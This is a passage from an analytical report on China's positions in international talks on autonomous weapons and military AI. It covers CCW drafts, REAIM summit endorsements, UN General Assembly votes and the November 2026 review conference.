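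Other states shared China's reluctance. Israel wanted the measures to be examples that states could use "where appropriate", and Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. At the preparatory meeting a week later, Russia said that states should decide the forms and methods of human control for themselves, according to the United Nations transcript. China was closer to these governments than to Pakistan on the measures, though Pakistan sided with China on vocabulary.

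The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, China called it a compromise but said some of its concerns about specific paragraphs were still unanswered. Sri Lanka complained that the draft now said people should consider the operational context only "as feasible", which could turn a legal duty into a matter of military preference.

Paragraph 36 differs between drafts. In July, it contained the general requirement for human judgement and control, together with four measures. By the last evening, after the chair had rearranged the text, it was evidently the list of measures. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye cited paragraph 36(d) a few hours before the report's adoption and put on record that the provision did not prevent a weapon from acting autonomously within mission parameters that a human had already authorised. The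 measure on mission parameters had therefore survived China's objection. Türkiye's interpretation would meet much of China's concern, but it is one state's interpretation, and Türkiye also denied that the text created new legal standards.

The adopted report kept the chair's order, "control and human judgment", so China did not get the wording it had supported. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the report's affirmation that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but regretted that the final version dropped references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These deletions weaken human control in practice, because an operator can hardly direct a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict or explain. Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United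 States, but not China, among the states that had weakened the text.

### What the armed forces do

Mako mainly criticizes China's wording for leaving considerable room for supervised autonomy, in which a person watches the weapon but does not approve every attack. The wording does leave that room. Mako adds that China is developing many of the capabilities that its proposed ban would not cover, but does not identify a particular weapon or explain how its operators would control it.

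Chinese military writing partly supports this concern. The late-2021 article in the armed forces' newspaper assigned execution to machines and planning and final decisions to humans, which is something close to supervision or advance limits. The writers who wanted drones to act independently after losing contact went further, and their proposal contradicts the Chinese delegate's September 2026 example of small weapons that deactivate when they lose their connection. The air force's 2018 contest for autonomous swarms shows that interest in autonomy extended beyond articles.

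This evidence shows that Chinese officers have wanted more autonomy, especially where an enemy might jam communications. It does not show whether the military has adopted the idea as doctrine, what its current weapons do when they lose contact, or whether operators must approve strikes. The articles are five years old, a long time in this field. Kania's point about the military's centralised command is also a reason to expect caution. Human Rights Watch refers to a growing number of reports that armies are using autonomous weapons on the battlefield, but names no country.

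Weapons reviews could answer some of these questions. China is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and Article 36 requires it to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. A serious review of the twenty drones would test how often the software misidentifies trucks and whether an operator could correct it in time. Mako reports that China discloses very little about its reviews. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how thorough the reviews are or whether reviewers consider human control.

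Mako finds the other major powers similarly secretive about the autonomous weapons they are building, so secrecy alone does not show that China's commitment is less sincere than theirs. The American record is also ambiguous. During a public dispute in early 2026 over military use of AI, the reported terms of a contract between OpenAI and the Pentagon became known. They barred the company's AI from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The terms, as Varella quotes them, do not specify when human control is required and, like China's 2022 paper, leave the decisive question to a national authority.

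Public displays of weapons also cannot show whether a human must approve each strike. A drone that waits for approval and one that fires unless someone vetoes the strike could be the same aircraft with one software setting changed. To know which kind an army has, outsiders would need to see its operating rules, its test results or the software itself. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data.

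## What China has endorsed, declined and voted for

China has backed general statements on military AI but has mostly withheld support from texts that specify what governments should do. It endorsed the outcome of the first international summit on the subject in 2023 and declined to endorse the outcomes of the next two. In November 2025 it voted for a UN resolution on military AI and abstained on another about autonomous weapons. A year later it did not block a Geneva mandate that leaves open whether there will be a treaty on such weapons.

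### Three summits

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) take place outside the UN. The hosts propose a text that is not legally binding, and each government decides whether to endorse it. China cannot block a REAIM text the way it can block a CCW protocol.

| Summit and outcome | Date | States in support | On human control | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, call to action | 15–16 February 2023 | About 60 | Appropriate safeguards and human oversight | Endorsed |
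| Seoul, Blueprint for Action | 9–10 September 2024 | 61 | Appropriate human involvement, plus human control over nuclear use | Declined |
| A Coruña, declaration | 4–5 February 2026 | 35 | Human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command | Declined |

China endorsed the Hague call to action, although its ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, told the summit that countries should oppose the pursuit of absolute military advantage through AI and should work through the UN. The text was short and general. It acknowledged that people have limited time and capacity to oversee AI systems, but left each government to decide what oversight should involve.

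The Seoul Blueprint was more detailed. In its *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes it as a roadmap for establishing norms. Under the Blueprint, responsible use means obeying international law, holding humans accountable, making AI reliable and easier to explain, and keeping an appropriate level of human involvement. About a third of the more than 90 states represented in Seoul did not endorse the Blueprint, but the United States did.

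China sent a delegation to the summit but did not support the Blueprint. When journalists asked about the summit, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the delegation had explained China's principles there. She pointed to President Xi's 2023 Initiative and said China would remain open and constructive, but did not explain why it had not supported the Blueprint.

At A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 governments present supported the declaration, and both China and the United States declined. The declaration's 20 principles covered risk assessment, testing, training and sharing information about national oversight. According to the foreign ministry, Li Chijiang restated China's principle of human control at the same meeting.

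The Seoul wording on human control is unlikely to have been the obstacle to China's endorsement. "Appropriate" human involvement gives a government more freedom than China's own formula, which requires relevant weapons to always be under human control. If China meant that formula seriously, it could have accepted the Seoul wording without changing its position.

### Why China may have declined

China gave no reason after Seoul and does not appear to have given one after A Coruña, so every explanation is an inference.

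One possible explanation is that the later texts were more demanding. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised the summit process, said after A Coruña that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. This fits the fall in support from about 60 states to 35, and China's requests in Geneva in September 2026 for looser measures of control. China publishes very little about how it reviews new weapons, so a principle on sharing information about national oversight would probably have been unwelcome. But the texts were voluntary, and the information-sharing principle applied only where it was consistent with national security, so China could have endorsed them and done little.

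Another explanation is that China prefers to make rules at the UN. Tan Jian expressed that preference at The Hague, but China endorsed the outcome there, so the preference alone cannot explain the later refusals. China's voting record is better evidence for this explanation. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two summits, were the main sponsors of a General Assembly resolution on military AI in November 2025. According to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), China voted for the resolution as a whole and for all 14 paragraphs on which members voted separately. It had declined to endorse the outcome of the Seoul summit a little over a year earlier.

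That vote does not clearly separate the two explanations. The resolution was largely about continuing the discussion, so China may have supported it because it was undemanding, because it was a UN text, or both. A detailed set of measures adopted at the UN would be a clearer test. The closest example is the expert group's 2026 report, which China accepted after trying to make it less strict. This suggests that China will accept more detail in a forum where it has a veto.

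China and the United States both endorsed the Hague text and both declined the A Coruña declaration. They differed only over Seoul, so their rivalry explains less of China's record than it might seem to. Still, Chinese diplomats present arms control as a contest with the United States. Sun Xiaobo, who heads the foreign ministry's arms control department, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026 that Washington was "obsessed with absolute strategic advantages" and blamed American conduct for the stalemate in arms control, according to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026). The speech concerned nuclear forces and missile defence and does not explain China's decisions on AI.

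### The nuclear clause

Some observers thought China's real difficulty with the Seoul Blueprint was its clause on nuclear weapons, which called for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

Two months later, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed a similar principle, the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May of that year, Paul Dean of the US State Department had urged China and Russia to match a commitment by the United States, Britain and France that only humans would make such decisions.

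The Lima statement shows that China did not object to human control over nuclear use as such, but China could still have objected to the Seoul clause, which was considerably wider. Suppose that software sorts satellite and radar data and warns a leader of incoming missiles. If the leader then decides whether to retaliate, the arrangement satisfies the Lima statement because a human has made the decision. The Seoul clause would also require people to be involved in producing the warning, because the warning informs the decision. A government that is modernising its early-warning systems, and says little about them, could easily accept the Lima statement and refuse the Seoul clause.

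The setting may also have mattered, because in Lima the two presidents spoke as equals and China did not have to join a text drafted by an American ally. Both governments published the commitment in their accounts of the meeting, but they neither defined "control" nor set up a way to verify the commitment.

Other nuclear powers have also resisted broader language. A later resolution in the disarmament committee called for human oversight and control within the systems that govern nuclear weapons. It passed by 115 votes to eight, with the United States and other nuclear-armed states among those opposed, according to Transcend's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*. The United States had changed presidents since the Lima meeting with Xi, so its two positions are not strictly comparable.

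### Votes at the General Assembly

The General Assembly adopts resolutions by majority, and no member has a veto. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, votes first, and the full assembly votes some weeks later. The resolutions are recommendations, so a state risks little by supporting one. An abstention therefore reveals more about a state's position than it would on a treaty.

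| First Committee vote | Subject | For–against–abstaining | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 164–5–8 | Abstained |
| 5 November 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 161–3–13 | Not among the opponents |
| 6 November 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 156–5–8 | Abstained |
| 6 November 2025 | Military AI | 163–5–5 | In favour |
| 29 October 2026 | Autonomous weapons | 163–5–9 | Not among the opponents |

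The published vote totals for 2024 and 2026 do not show whether China voted in favour or abstained. Belarus, North Korea and Russia cast the three votes against in 2024. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents in October 2026 as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

The resolutions on autonomous weapons became more demanding between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 states agreed that the international community urgently needed to address the problem. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York open to all UN members, as Stop Killer Robots reported in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. In 2025 the sponsors asked the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", a phrase that Stop Killer Robots highlighted in *156 states support UNGA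 resolution on autonomous weapons*. By October 2026 the sponsors wanted the CCW to "advance to negotiations".

Support in the full assembly rose from 152 states in 2023 to 166 in 2024, according to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. In December 2025, 164 states voted in favor, six voted against and seven abstained.

China has abstained in votes on autonomous weapons, while a large majority of states have voted in favour. Russia opposed the first resolution in 2023 and was still voting against in 2026. The United States voted in favour in 2023 but against in 2026. On military AI, China voted in favour in 2025, while Russia and the United States voted against.

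China's abstention in November 2025 is better explained by its view that negotiations were premature than by dislike of talks outside the CCW. The resolution's sponsors were looking ahead to negotiations, and China had told the same committee in late October that it did not think the time had come. Dislike of outside talks might explain an abstention on a resolution that moved discussion to New York, but the November resolution asked the CCW itself to finish the work.

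### "When the conditions are mature"

In its *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China called the CCW the most appropriate forum and supported negotiating a legally binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". It said states should first seek consensus on "working characterisations", meaning a description of the weapons under discussion, and on the scope of the regulation, or which of those weapons the rules would cover and how.

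There is a sensible argument for agreeing on a definition before negotiating. A government that starts negotiating without knowing whether "autonomous weapon" includes its air defences takes a risk, and it may refuse to join the resulting agreement. China had complained since 2016 that states were discussing rules without an agreed definition.

One weakness of this argument is that states usually settle a treaty's scope by negotiating it, since how broadly a government will define a weapon depends on what the treaty would forbid. Requiring agreement on scope first means that states must complete much of the negotiation before it can formally begin. China has also never said what would show that conditions had matured. Under the consensus rule, each member can decide that for itself, so the condition sets no deadline for China and does not require it to explain a delay.

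In its November 2025 working paper, China listed adherence to consensus as one of three principles for the CCW, along with national responsibility and practical results.

The expert group's report of September 2026 partly met China's first requirement, because the group agreed on a characterisation of LAWS, which the American delegate said had "long eluded us". The chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting for the review conference that the group had met formally for 30 days over three years. According to the United Nations transcript, the group recommended that the conference endorse its elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

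The second requirement was harder to judge. France said the report confirmed a division between weapons to prohibit and weapons to regulate, which is also the basic structure of China's 2022 proposal. It then listed what was still missing, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced out important paragraphs at the last minute. China could therefore have argued either way about whether the conditions were now mature.

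At the preparatory meeting, China's delegate welcomed the report, supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention, and hoped that "consensus-based negotiations" would produce a "mutually acceptable mandate for next step work". Those negotiations would be about the mandate, and the delegate did not ask for negotiations on a treaty.

Other governments were more definite than China. Austria and South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate, and Austria warned that "another deliberative mandate will not solve" the remaining disputes. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but would accept a mix of binding and political commitments. India preferred further structured deliberation. The United States asked for several more years of work on how existing law applies, with subgroups for legal and technical questions. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. China's statement,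 which was among the shortest, was compatible with nearly any of these outcomes.

Unlike Russia, China still accepts in principle that there should be a binding instrument. A diplomat trying to bring China into a treaty could ask which parts of the characterisation or scope remained unsettled, whereas the argument with Russia would be about whether to have new rules.

### The review conference of November 2026

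Two proposals tested China's condition. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama called for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, suggested a draft mandate with a slower timetable of 15 negotiating days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol at the end.

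China had called for a protocol in earlier years. Schialer's plan required China to agree only that it was time to start work on one. States would still have had two years to argue about its scope, and China could still have blocked the result.

The conference opened on 16 November and ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail how the proposal shrank. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text.

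On Friday a compromise text referred to a "framework protocol", a term few delegates could explain. Later versions that night referred instead to a protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to an instrument without that presumption. Under the text at about 2 a.m., states would still negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to including prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

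The agreed mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but it does not decide whether the instrument will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement in 2026.

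Løvold writes for a newsletter from Lex International, a group that campaigns for new international law, and plainly regards the outcome as a failure. But in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, activists also blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Neither account mentions China. Both sides of the argument therefore have very little evidence of what China did that week, and its short statement in September remains the best public guide to what it wanted.

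China's silence in these accounts has several possible explanations. China may have been content with a protocol but seen no need to fight for one. It may have preferred the weaker mandate and let Russia take the blame for insisting on it, to avoid antagonizing the many developing countries that wanted negotiations. Or its delegates may have intervened behind closed doors, where the decisive bargaining took place. The second explanation fits China's requests for looser text earlier in the autumn, but there is no direct evidence for it.

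Any member could have blocked the final text, and China did not. The mandate suits China's stated position well because states will keep working on the characterisation and scope, decisions will require consensus, and China need not say before 2028 whether the conditions are mature.

The pressure may instead come from outside the CCW. Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, as supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did. In September South Africa and India had both warned against moving the discussion or creating parallel rules. If a group of states went ahead anyway, China could not veto their treaty, but the treaty would bind China only if it joined.
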